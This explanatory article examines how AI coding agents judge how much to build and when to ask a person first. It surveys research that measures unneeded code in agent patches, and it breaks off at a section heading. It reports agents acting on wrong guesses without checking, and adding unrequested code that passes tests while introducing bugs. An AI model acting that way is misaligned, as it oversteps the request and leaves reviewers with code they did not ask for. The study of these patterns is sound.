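# How AI coding agents judge complexity and decide when to ask a person first

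## The two decisions inside a coding request

AI coding agents use a large language model to write and change software on a person's behalf. The requests they receive are often very short, such as "fix this bug" or "retry failed uploads", and leave a lot unspecified. Before writing much code, the agent therefore has to decide how much to build and whether to check with the person first.

A language model on its own only produces text. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, explains how software uses that text to carry out actions such as editing files. The model's input includes a list of tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "run this command". When the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the updated conversation, and the process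 repeats until the work ends. A coding agent is the model and this software together, working through a programming task in many steps.

The ordinary software in that loop is called the harness, and examples include Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenHands. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code defines Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness around it, which supplies file access, command execution, permission checks, memory and the loop itself. The harness also sends the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. This prompt can run to hundreds of lines, and users normally never see it. Users can add their own standing instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session.

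The agent's final output is a patch, the set of lines it has changed. Researchers often judge a patch by comparing it with the developer patch, the change a human developer made for the same task.

### One request, two sizes

Suppose people use an application to upload files to a server, and the uploads sometimes fail. The application's developer types "retry failed uploads" to a coding agent.

The agent could put a loop of about ten lines around the existing upload call. If an attempt fails, the program waits a second and retries, waits a little longer and retries once more, then shows the same error as before. Or the agent could build a job queue. The program would save each failed upload in a new database table, and a separate worker process would keep retrying them, for hours if necessary. The queue also adds a dependency, an outside package that the team must keep up to date.

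Both versions satisfy the three-word request, but they behave differently if the application closes between two attempts. The loop stops for good, while the queue resumes where it left off. Whether this matters depends on the product. Someone uploading a profile picture will just click again, but an engineer sending inspection records over a bad signal might lose a day's work. The request doesn't include this information, and the code may not either.

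The agent has four moves, and each turns out differently depending on what the developer had in mind.

| Move | If brief retries were enough | If uploads must survive a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Build the loop, say nothing | Done | Files go missing, and nobody knows until a customer complains |
| Build the queue, say nothing | A table, a worker and a package to review and maintain for no benefit | Done, if this is the kind of queue the team wanted |
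| Ask first | One interruption, then the loop | One interruption, then the queue |
| Build the loop and state the assumption | Done, plus a sentence to read | The developer reads the sentence and asks for more |

Stating the assumption is probably the best option for this request, but it works only if the developer reads the statement, and only because ten lines of code are easy to throw away. If an agent deletes old records and then mentions that it assumed nobody wanted them, the developer may not be able to get them back.

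### Complexity the problem requires and complexity the solution adds

The usual vocabulary for the first decision comes from Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divides the difficulties of software into essence, those inherent in software itself, and accidents, those that come from how it is currently produced. ("Accidental" here has Aristotle's sense of incidental, not mistaken.) Having to think in registers and bits was an accidental difficulty, and high-level programming languages removed much of it. Matching the interfaces of other people's systems is an essential difficulty, even when those interfaces are arbitrary, because redesigning one's own program can't remove it. Applied to code, the distinction separates the complexity that the problem requires from the complexity that a particular solution adds.

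Even a simple upload retry has some essential complexity. The server may have stored the file just before the connection broke, in which case a careless retry leaves two copies. Some failures are permanent, such as a file over the size limit. A loop that ignores these cases is too simple for the problem. The queue seems to be accidental complexity unless uploads must survive a restart. If they must, storing them on disk is essential. So the same code can be essential or accidental, in Brooks's terms, depending on a requirement the developer may not have written down. This connects the two decisions, because an agent may not be able to tell from the code how much to build.

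An agent can do more than a task needs in two ways. Over-engineering means adding abstractions, options, layers or safeguards that the present task doesn't need. Over-editing means changing more existing code than the task requires, whether or not the result is more complex. An agent that adds the loop and also renames every variable in the upload module has over-edited without over-engineering. Putting an unneeded queue in new files is over-engineering but not over-editing, because it leaves the existing code alone.

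In practice they often occur together, and researchers don't always distinguish them. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses "over-editing" for any working repair that changes more than the minimal fix, including by adding code. In its opening example, changing one line fixes an off-by-one boundary in a function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation, type conversion and resampling of the data. Both repairs pass the same five tests. Nobody had asked for the extra code, though some of it may guard against inputs that the tests don't try. Estimates of how common such excess is depend heavily on how it is counted. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports that, on one widely used benchmark, agents' patches could lose about 11% of their separable pieces of code without failing a test.

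### "You aren't gonna need it"

Programmers had a rule against the speculative queue long before agents could build one. "You aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI, comes from Extreme Programming, a method that took shape in the 1990s and expects requirements to keep changing. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Kent Beck recalls that his colleague Chet Hendrickson wanted to build a complicated version of something at once because the simple one would be insufficient within three weeks. Beck told him he wasn't going to need it, and answered every objection the same way until Hendrickson walked away. InfoQ's *Martin Fowler on "Yagni"* (2015) quotes Ron Jeffries, another founder of the method, who advised programmers to implement things when they need them, "never when you just foresee that you need them".

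Martin Fowler makes the fullest case for the rule in *Yagni* (2015). He imagines an insurer that is adding storm risk to its pricing software and knows it will want piracy risk in six months. If the team builds both now and the piracy business never materialises, the work is wasted. If it does materialise, the storm product has still shipped two months late, and every feature written in the meantime has had to work around code that nobody was using. The team may also have learned enough by then to want the piracy code done differently. Fowler puts the odds of building an unnecessary feature at two in three or worse, based on research at Microsoft in which only a third of features improved the metrics they were meant to improve. That figure applies only loosely to something like a retry queue, because a feature can be needed without improving a metric, and the Microsoft features were visible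 to customers. Fowler's practical test applies better. He suggests imagining the change you'd have to make later if you wait, and going from the loop to the queue later means replacing ten lines.

Beck thinks YAGNI still applies when an agent can write the queue in minutes. Most of Beck's piece is text that a language model generated for other language models, after Beck found in conversation that a model did not understand the principle. It argues that YAGNI was never mainly about saving typing. Building structure early commits a project to a guess and puts the investment ahead of the return, and neither problem shrinks when the code is free. Fast generation just makes the rule easier to break. This seems right as far as it goes, and an agent that can build the queue quickly today can also build it quickly next month, so waiting now has less of a downside too.

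But treating every difficult retrofit as just another prediction that might be wrong takes the argument too far, because some things can't be added later at all. *YAGNI exceptions*, by Luke Plant, who otherwise believes in the rule, lists version numbers in file formats and protocols, logging, and timestamps on database records. A program can't recover data it never collected. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs* (for "probably are gonna need its"), adds the kill switch that lets a company force old copies of a mobile app to upgrade, which no one can add to copies already on people's phones. Willison would override YAGNI where adding something later takes far more work than adding it now, or where experience suggests that the early work will be worth it many times over.

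Fowler allows for much of this by applying the rule only to additions that make the software more complex before they are useful, and by exempting work that keeps code easy to change, such as tests and refactoring. Fowler also admits that following the rule sometimes leads to a change that takes a lot of work and that an earlier change would have avoided, and that such cases are hard to spot in advance.

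For the uploads, this suggests that the agent should add one line to log the time and reason for each failure, because without that record nobody can find out later whether three attempts were enough. The queue can wait a month, and the only loss would be the uploads that fail permanently in that time. The rule doesn't cover whether those uploads matter, so if they do, someone has to tell the agent.

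### Asking what to build and asking permission

Agents already interrupt people a great deal, but often to get permission rather than to clarify the task. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its agent separates two situations in which Claude requests input. With an approval prompt, the agent has already chosen an action, such as deleting files, and needs permission to use the tool that carries it out. With a clarification question, the agent asks for missing information or for a choice between approaches, such as which database to use for a new project. Anthropic's software handles both through the same mechanism, which pauses the agent until the person answers, so it's easy to treat them as the same thing.

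They serve quite different purposes. Suppose the agent chooses the queue without telling the developer. It then asks permission to install the package, create the database table, start the worker and run the tests, and the developer approves each step. The agent has never asked whether the developer wanted a queue. An attentive developer might infer the design from the first prompt and object, but refusing an installation only blocks that one action. It doesn't tell the agent that uploads needn't survive a restart, and the agent may look for a different package.

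OpenAI defines its approval policy for Codex in the same terms, as rules for when the agent must ask before taking an action. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* that the approval system covered actions but not choices, such as whether a renamed function should keep working under its old name. Codex has since gained a separate tool that lets the model ask the user such questions. Plan mode in Claude Code falls somewhere between approving actions and asking about choices. The agent researches the task without editing source files, then presents a plan, so the developer approves a design. If the plan included a queue, the developer would at least be able to see that before the agent built it.

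### Karpathy's complaint

On 26 January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, described both failures in a post on X about several weeks of programming with Claude. A reader quoted the passage in the Hacker News thread that bigwheels (2026) opened about the post. Karpathy wrote that the models' most common mistake was to guess wrongly at what the user wanted and "just run along" with the guess instead of checking it. They didn't seek clarification, point out inconsistencies or present tradeoffs. They would also write over 1,000 lines of brittle, overcomplicated code, then immediately agree and cut it to 100 when Karpathy asked whether something simpler would do.

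Karpathy made this complaint as someone who favours coding agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he went from 80% manual coding in November to 80% agent work in December, and that he called the change a "net huge improvement". His complaint is one expert's impression of models that their makers have since replaced, but it resonated with other people, who turned it into an instruction file for agents, prompts.chat's *Karpathy Guidelines*.

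The 1,000-line case differs from the wrong assumptions that Karpathy mentions alongside it. His objection added no new requirement, and the short version followed immediately, so the model could evidently have written it the first time. Better judgement about size would have made a clarifying question unnecessary. With the uploads, the agent lacks a fact that good taste in code can't supply. Karpathy also mentions that the problems persisted despite "a few simple attempts" to fix them through instructions in CLAUDE.md, and that they eased in plan mode. Neither remark amounts to a test, but both raise the question of who is making the decisions.

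Suppose an agent gets the three-word request, builds the ten-line loop and asks nothing. The model may have judged that brief retries would do. The company behind the harness may have written a line into the system prompt against adding anything the user hadn't requested. Or the developer may have put "no new dependencies" into CLAUDE.md months ago and forgotten about it. The patch would look the same in all three cases. A developer can also be using a setting without having chosen it. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions in the user's place. When people say that an agent "decides for itself", they can mean the model's own judgement, a rule its maker wrote, or a setting the user chose, and changing any of these can change what the agent builds and whether it asks.

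## How unnecessary code in a patch is measured

Researchers need a way to measure unnecessary code before they can tell whether a different model, harness or instruction makes an agent build less. They have tried four methods, from loosest to strictest: comparing the patch's size with the developer's patch, scoring the code's structure, giving a judge a written definition of excess, and removing each piece of the patch and rerunning the tests. The choice matters because the same agents can look bloated by one measure and slightly leaner than human developers by another.

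Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects. Each task has a developer patch and a set of tests. An agent resolves a task if its final patch passes the tests, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. The studies of patch size and code removal include only passing patches, so they measure extra code in patches that already work.

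### Counting changed lines

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard in November 2025, with the developer patches for the same tasks. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system added and deleted 122% more lines in total and touched 13% more files. Luo and colleagues call this verbosity and consider it a systemic problem because someone has to review the extra changes.

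The 122% figure depends partly on the averaging method. It is the mean of each task's ratio of agent lines to developer lines, which gives a lot of weight to tiny fixes. Suppose a developer fixed one bug by changing 1 line and another by changing 50, and an agent changed 4 lines and 40. The agent changed fewer lines overall, 44 against 51, but the mean of its two ratios (4 and 0.8) is 2.4, or +140%.

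Extra tests and scripts explain the most extreme cases. The four systems that exceeded +1,000% are also the four that most often edited tests or left behind scripts for reproducing the bug. One of them, built on the model GLM 4.6, did so in 320 of its 341 resolved tasks and reached +15,143%. But tests and scripts can't explain all of the results on that leaderboard, because the median system edited tests or left scripts behind in only 7 tasks, and a system called Trae, which never did, was still at +98%.

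Test files account for most of the extra lines in newer models' patches. Goel and colleagues tested 18 models in a single harness, GitHub Copilot CLI, and found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Test files made up 60% of all the lines the agents changed. Outside test files the ratio fell to 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86, meaning that the median model changed slightly less code than the developers. The overall ratio is also inflated because SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their patch, so only the agents' tests are counted.

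The different averaging and the newer models could each explain the gap between +122% and 0.86, and it's hard to say how much each contributes. Either way, total line count seems a poor guide to over-engineering, since it counts a useful test the same as a useless abstraction.

How much of a patch counts as unnecessary also depends on the patch it is compared with. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, looked at 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved across five benchmarks. Its patches were typically larger than the reference patches on FeatBench, smaller on FeatureBench, and close in size on the other three. FeatureBench creates a task by deleting at least 100 lines of working code and having the agent restore the feature. About a third of the lines in its reference patches are comments and documentation, which an agent may not need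 to restore to pass the tests. Shayanfar and colleagues conclude that a reference patch is a point of comparison, not a required size. They add that size doesn't measure review effort, because a long, explicit solution may be easier to follow than a short, complicated one.

### Scoring the structure of the code

Complexity scores estimate how hard code is to follow. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, a 2026 paper on how the values in an agent's prompt affect the programs it writes, uses the two common scores. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so a function without branches scores 1 and each added condition or loop raises the score. Cognitive complexity adds penalties for nesting and for breaks in control flow.

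Luo and colleagues calculated cyclomatic complexity for each edited file before and after the patch. In the median system, agents' patches added 44% more complexity than the developers' did. This is better evidence than the line count, because documentation adds lines but no branches. They also tried Halstead time, which uses the operators and operands in code to estimate how long it took to write. The median difference was only 6%, but individual systems ranged from −14,812% to +901%. The extreme figures probably arise because the developer's change barely moves the score in some cases, and dividing by such a small number gives an enormous result.

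Neither score separates complexity that the problem requires from complexity that the solution adds. In the upload retry from the previous section, a check that stops the program from resending an oversized file adds a branch, but so does a check for a condition that can't occur. Five wrapper classes whose methods just call each other add hardly any branches, although they're clearly over-engineered.

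Splitting up code can also improve a score without removing anything. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) measures "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. When researchers showed agents the scores of the functions they had just changed, erosion fell and the code stayed correct. Lower erosion makes those functions easier to test, but an agent can achieve it by splitting a large unnecessary function into four small ones, which leaves the unnecessary code in place.

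### Giving a judge a definition

A person or a language model can look at the design itself, given a definition of what to look for. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote one for a model that compares an agent's patch with the developer patch and explains why the agent's is longer. They define "overengineered" as introducing "unnecessary abstraction or architectural complexity". Their examples are

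- new classes, functions or modules that the developer patch doesn't need
- options for flexibility that nobody requires
- a generic solution where a specific fix would do
- layers of indirection, such as wrappers and factories
- infrastructure for future extensions that nobody asked for.

The definition is narrower than everyday usage. The judge has a separate category, "verbose implementation", for patches that do the same thing in more lines, and others for excessive documentation, unneeded safeguards and changes beyond the request. Separate categories are useful because the remedies differ. Someone can shorten a wordy loop without making a design decision, but removing a plugin system means deciding that the project won't have plugins.

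Wang and colleagues' instructions also require the judge to give at least one reason for the extra length. The results can therefore show which kinds of excess are common among longer patches, but not how many of those patches have none. The judge also treats the developer's patch as the standard, so the retry queue would count as overengineered if the developer had written a loop, but not if the developer had written a queue.

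Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, instead looked at complaints, searching 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and confirming 547 safety failures, which they define broadly enough to include damage to a project's maintainability. One of their labels, "unwarranted abstraction", means "over-engineering of trivial tasks by injecting unnecessary design". They distinguish it from a structural design flaw, where the code is necessary but badly organised. In their example, an agent generated wrappers around an old version of a deployment script when it could have just updated the existing function.

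The two labels together cover 25 of the 547 incidents. This is a poor measure of how common over-engineering is, because people rarely file a bug report over one unnecessary class, and the search was for safety problems. One advantage of the incidents over benchmark patches is that a user had objected to the result.

Model judges can be unreliable even on simpler questions. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper, tested a model that was given the developer's patch and had to decide whether another patch was valid. Its agreement with the consensus of human reviewers was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A more elaborate method with a rubric for each task did better, but that judge still rejected five patches partly for compilation errors, though all five had run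 and passed their tests. Deciding whether an abstraction is unnecessary seems harder than deciding whether a patch is valid, so a single model's verdict on it deserves some caution.

### Removing each piece and rerunning the tests

Goel and colleagues avoid asking anyone's opinion. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, works like this:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original code, keeping track of which step wrote each line. If the result doesn't match the submitted patch exactly, discard the run.
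2. Split the patch into pieces. A piece is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as a single piece. Sort the pieces into code, tests, documentation, configuration and mere comments or formatting.
3. Trace each piece to the last step that changed it, and label that step by its purpose, such as reproducing the bug or writing the fix.
4. Undo one piece, leave the rest of the patch in place, and run the task's tests. If the tests now fail, the piece is needed. Put it back and repeat for the next piece.

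The share of needed pieces is the patch's necessity precision. Write $U$ for the set of pieces, $S$ for the finished code and $S \ominus u$ for the finished code with piece $u$ undone. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Then

$$n(u) = 1 - \mathcal{O}(S \ominus u), \qquad NP = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} n(u).$$

Suppose an agent's retry patch has five pieces of code: an import of the sleep function, a setting for the number of attempts, the retry loop, a check that stops retrying if the file is too large, and a guard that supplies a default name when a file has none. One test makes an upload fail twice and then succeed. Another submits an oversized file and expects a single attempt. Undoing any of the first four pieces makes a test fail, but undoing the guard doesn't, so four of the five pieces are needed and the score is 0.8. Without the oversized-file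 test, the same patch would score 0.6.

Undoing pieces one at a time also misses unnecessary pieces that depend on each other. Suppose the agent had built the job queue, with a new database table, a worker and a call that adds failed uploads to the queue. Removing any one of these stops the retries, so every piece counts as needed and the queue can score a perfect 1. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 shows only that no single piece can be removed, and that several may still be removable together. Finding the smallest possible patch would mean searching through combinations of edits, which isn't feasible for a whole repository. The strictest of the four measures is therefore good at finding stray additions to a design, but will usually miss a design that is too big from the start.

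### What the removal study found

The study covers 7,660 resolved runs: 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The models come from four companies and include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Goel and colleagues count part of a patch as an extra edit if the benchmark's tests pass without it or if it changes a test file, which those tests can't check. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation. On DeepSWE, where the tasks mostly involve building features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

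The tests the agents wrote were mostly worth having. The researchers planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the code that agents had patched. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total. A reviewer may still not want so many tests.

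The 11% of unneeded code mentioned in the previous section is the average for SWE-bench Verified. The average for DeepSWE was about 20%. The SWE-bench average understates how much unneeded code a reviewer would see in a big patch, because many patches contain only one piece of code. Undoing that piece undoes the fix, so those patches automatically score 1. About 26% of the pieces across all the patches were unneeded.

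Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Of the 3,987 unneeded pieces on SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 154 (about 4%) while exploring or reproducing the bug, and 83% while writing what they presented as the solution.

Goel and colleagues then checked whether the unneeded code did anything. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote small scripts that called the changed code, and the researchers ran the scripts with and without each piece. Removing the piece changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, for example by changing whether a nearby input caused an error. The rest were redundant checks and guards. The exact share depends on the model writing the scripts. GPT-6.1 Sol found a change in 89% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 81% on a sample that both examined.

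A reviewer can't safely skip unneeded code, because it can introduce bugs. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on automated repair, describes a model's patch to a program that decoded messages from tracking devices. The program needed one guard to ensure that two bytes remained before it read a status field, but the model added six guards across four read operations. One of them skipped the device's timestamp when too few bytes remained but didn't move past those bytes, so the program then read part of the timestamp as the status and recorded a wrong position. All the tests passed because none of them included a partial message.

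### Why the comparison with developers changes sign

Developers also write code that the tests don't need. By the tests alone, 33% of the pieces in developers' own SWE-bench patches are unneeded. (This is a pooled figure, so the one to set beside it is the agents' 26%. Averaged by patch, it's 14% for developers and 11% for agents.)

About a third of the developers' code isn't needed to pass the benchmark's tests, but the behaviour scripts suggest that much of it isn't superfluous. Removing the piece changed what the program did in 84% of the cases examined. A developer who fixes a bug may also fix the same mistake in a related function, or handle an input that the bug report didn't mention, and the tests may not cover either. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger changes, only about half of the developers' code is needed to pass the tests. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the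 share of unneeded code as an upper bound on the real excess.

They also tried a stronger check, which counts a piece as needed if removing it makes a test fail or removes behaviour that the developer patch also has. This check reverses the comparison.

| A piece is needed if removing it | Agents | Developers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails a test | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| fails a test, or removes behaviour that the developer patch shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
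| fails a test, or changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The reversal occurs because the developers' score is the same in the last two rows. A developer patch always shares its own behaviour, so under the stronger check, any piece of a developer's code that does something observable counts as needed. An agent's piece counts as needed only if the developer happened to make the same choice. The developer had made the same choice for 35% of the agents' unneeded pieces, and another 45% added behaviour that the developer patch didn't have.

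So the −4.5 doesn't show that agents overbuild more than people do, because this check can't catch a developer adding unrequested behaviour. The +2.3 isn't good evidence of the opposite either, since it counts untested but sensible fixes as excess. Which group overbuilds more depends on how one judges behaviour that nobody tested and the developer didn't include. The 45% seems more informative than either gap, because it means that nearly half of the agents' unneeded code made the program do something the developer had left out.

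### Better models don't reliably write less of it

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's resolve rate was almost unrelated to how much unneeded code it wrote (the rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision was −0.10). Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both resolved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded pieces of code per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Judged by the tests alone, only the three Gemini Flash models left significantly more unneeded code than developers did, and 11 of the 18 models left significantly less.

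On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a cruder measure, on which patches from the 12 top-ranked systems exceeded the developers' by 223% and those from the 12 lowest-ranked by 118%. More capable agents may add more than the task needs, or they may handle more situations that the tests don't cover. Goel and colleagues ran their behaviour scripts only on SWE-bench Verified, so the DeepSWE figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

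The harness made much less difference than the model. Across the 18 models, average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. Three models were run in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, and on the tasks each model resolved in both, its average differed by no more than 0.016 between the two. Six GPT models on DeepSWE scored about the same in Codex CLI as in Copilot CLI. This suggests that the amount of unnecessary code depends mostly on the model, at least when the harnesses are as similar as these.

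### Removing the excess afterwards

The simplest way to remove unneeded code is to have the agent review its own patch, if it can recognise such code. Goel and colleagues showed 17 of the models their finished patches and told them to justify each block of changes and drop any they couldn't justify. Where a model was no longer available, a closely related model reviewed its patches instead. The models dropped 9% of the code pieces. By the stronger check, 66% of the dropped pieces were unneeded, but the models had found only 36% of all the unneeded pieces. The removals broke 1.8% of the patches.

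The models hadn't seen the developer patch, but of the pieces that the tests didn't need, they dropped 41% of those that added behaviour missing from that patch and only 15% of those whose behaviour it shared. So models seem able to recognise some of what a request didn't call for, but don't fully use that ability while writing the code.

The alternative is to prune automatically. A program undoes each piece of the patch in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. This found 67% of the unneeded code, nearly twice as much as the self-audit, but it was much less accurate. Only 46% of what it removed was unneeded, and 11% of the patches stopped resolving their tasks. Most of the mistakes came from removing code for behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Pruning could also be used on only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches, because the others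 had no suitable test command or the command didn't pass reliably.

Removing only the pieces that both methods had marked kept 98% of the patches working but eliminated just 27% of the unneeded code. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed hardly helped, because it had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

### Whether anyone wanted the code

None of these measures shows whether a reviewer would have wanted the code, so they can count wanted code as unnecessary or miss code that nobody wanted. If the retry patch also included the logging line recommended in the previous section, the removal method would count that line as unneeded, because no test in the example would fail without it. A job queue in which every part depends on the others would get a perfect score, even if the developer would have rejected it immediately.

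Goel and colleagues checked their measure only indirectly. They looked at whether each piece of an agent's code was outside every function the developer had changed, since the developer probably wouldn't have written such code. This was true of 43% of the pieces that the tests didn't need and, by their counts, about 9% of the others. A piece's size predicted whether it was outside those functions no better than chance. So the removal method detects something that size doesn't, though more than half of the pieces it flags are in functions the developer also changed. Maintainers' decisions to merge or reject patches are more direct evidence, but a maintainer judges the whole patch and may reject it for reasons unrelated to size.

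Before running their study, Goel and colleagues planned to test whether their measure agrees with human judgements about which pieces of code to remove. They selected 80 pieces and had two language models label each one as required or as over-editing. The models agreed on 72. The human labels are still missing. Under the plan, Goel and colleagues would supply them after seeing the models' suggestions, and they don't necessarily know what the maintainers of the projects would accept.

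## What extra complexity costs over time

Unnecessary code in a working patch may cause no problems until someone has to change it, find a bug in it or work out why it exists. To measure these problems, researchers have followed whole projects for months, asked maintainers which patches they would accept, and had agents work on clean and messy versions of the same code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

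*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history. That file shows that someone set the tool up, but not how much anyone used it.

A fast-growing project might adopt Cursor and also get more complicated for other reasons. Hao He and colleagues therefore selected 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted it, matching them on programming language, age and recent activity. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they fitted a statistical model to data from all the months without Cursor, predicted how each adopting project would have developed without it, and compared the prediction with what happened. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without Cursor, and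 their trends before adoption didn't differ significantly.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Course over time |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6%, not significant | Up 55% in the first month, back to normal after two |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Three to five times as many at first, back to normal after two months |
| Warnings from a code checker | +30.3% | Persisted after the speed gain had gone |
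| Cognitive complexity of the whole codebase | +41.6% | Persisted after the speed gain had gone |

The complexity figure is a total, so it tends to rise whenever a project gains code. In a second model that accounted more fully for changes in codebase size, Cursor's own effect on complexity was about 9%, and its effect on warnings was no longer significant. Most of the added complexity therefore probably came with the added code. As with single patches, these scores don't show whether a project needed the code.

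He et al. also found that projects added fewer lines after their complexity rose, and they describe a cycle in which early speed slows later work. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's speed gain, far more than the 42% they observed. They think some developers got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Lines added is also a poor measure of speed if some of those lines were unnecessary.

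The quality results also depend on the statistical method. One alternative estimator gave changes of −3.8% in complexity and −10.5% in warnings, neither significant. He et al. suspect this estimator is too noisy for groups this small, but they advise caution about the quality findings. The data run from 2024 to August 2025, and Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025.

Three of the same researchers repeated the study with more autonomous agents, which most of the projects adopted in spring and summer 2025. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* that complexity rose by 35% in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools and by 43% in projects that already used AI editors. Only the first group gained much speed. In the second group, complexity was already significantly higher two months before adoption, so the agents can't fully explain the increase.

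*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents, mostly Claude Code, with 77 similar projects. It counted architectural smells, which are warning signs in how the parts of a program depend on each other, such as two packages that each need the other. Over about six months, the adopters' code grew by 12.8%, but the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, which could easily be due to chance). Agents may make individual functions harder to follow without making the program's overall structure worse, although six months is a short time for structural problems to develop.

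### Patches that maintainers turned down

Maintainers can reject excess code before their project has to maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested how often that would happen. PRs, or pull requests, are patches submitted for a project to accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three Python projects review 296 agent patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 developer patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told who had written each patch.

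The maintainers accepted only 68% of those developer patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the agents' test-passing patches.

Excess complexity explains an unknown share of these rejections. Reviewers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The quality category includes verbose code, bad style and ignoring the project's conventions, and METR doesn't separate them. The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. METR also deleted leftover debugging files and told reviewers to ignore testing requirements, which excluded some of the clutter described in the previous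 section.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so the rejection rate for today's models could be quite different.

### Where the 0.94 comes from

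The blog post *Stronger Models, More Bloated Code* cites a July 2026 paper for the claim that code gets more bloated as models get stronger, and gives a correlation of 0.94. The paper, *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026), dates from May, and the 0.94 correlation does not involve model strength.

The rank correlation is between an application's total lines of code and its number of architectural smells. The sample was 20 applications, made from four increasingly detailed requests for each of five programs, such as a Pac-Man game and an online bookshop. Qwen-Coder 480B wrote all 20, so model strength couldn't be correlated with anything. It worked inside MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer.

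The correlation shows that bigger applications had more flaws, which is unsurprising for a count of total flaws rather than flaws per line. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found a similar pattern in code by both people and language models, with correlations above 0.9 between a task's complexity and the strength of code smells. But Larsen and Moghaddam's Java projects grew without gaining a significant number of smells, so more code doesn't always mean a worse design.

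The claim about stronger models comes from a separate experiment in which five models each attempted 90 programming-contest problems. Zhu and colleagues counted the functions that were too long. Qwen-Coder 480B wrote 11, its smaller 30B version 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 2 and Llama 3.3 none, compared with 1 in the human solutions. These numbers are small, and Gemini, a flagship model, did better than the smaller Qwen. The counts also include solutions that didn't work, and weaker models often gave short, inadequate answers, which can make their code look tidier than that of models that seriously attempted the problem.

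The removal study in the previous section is better evidence for the general idea, although its results on long tasks couldn't separate excess from thoroughness either.

### Whether agents fail more often on messy code

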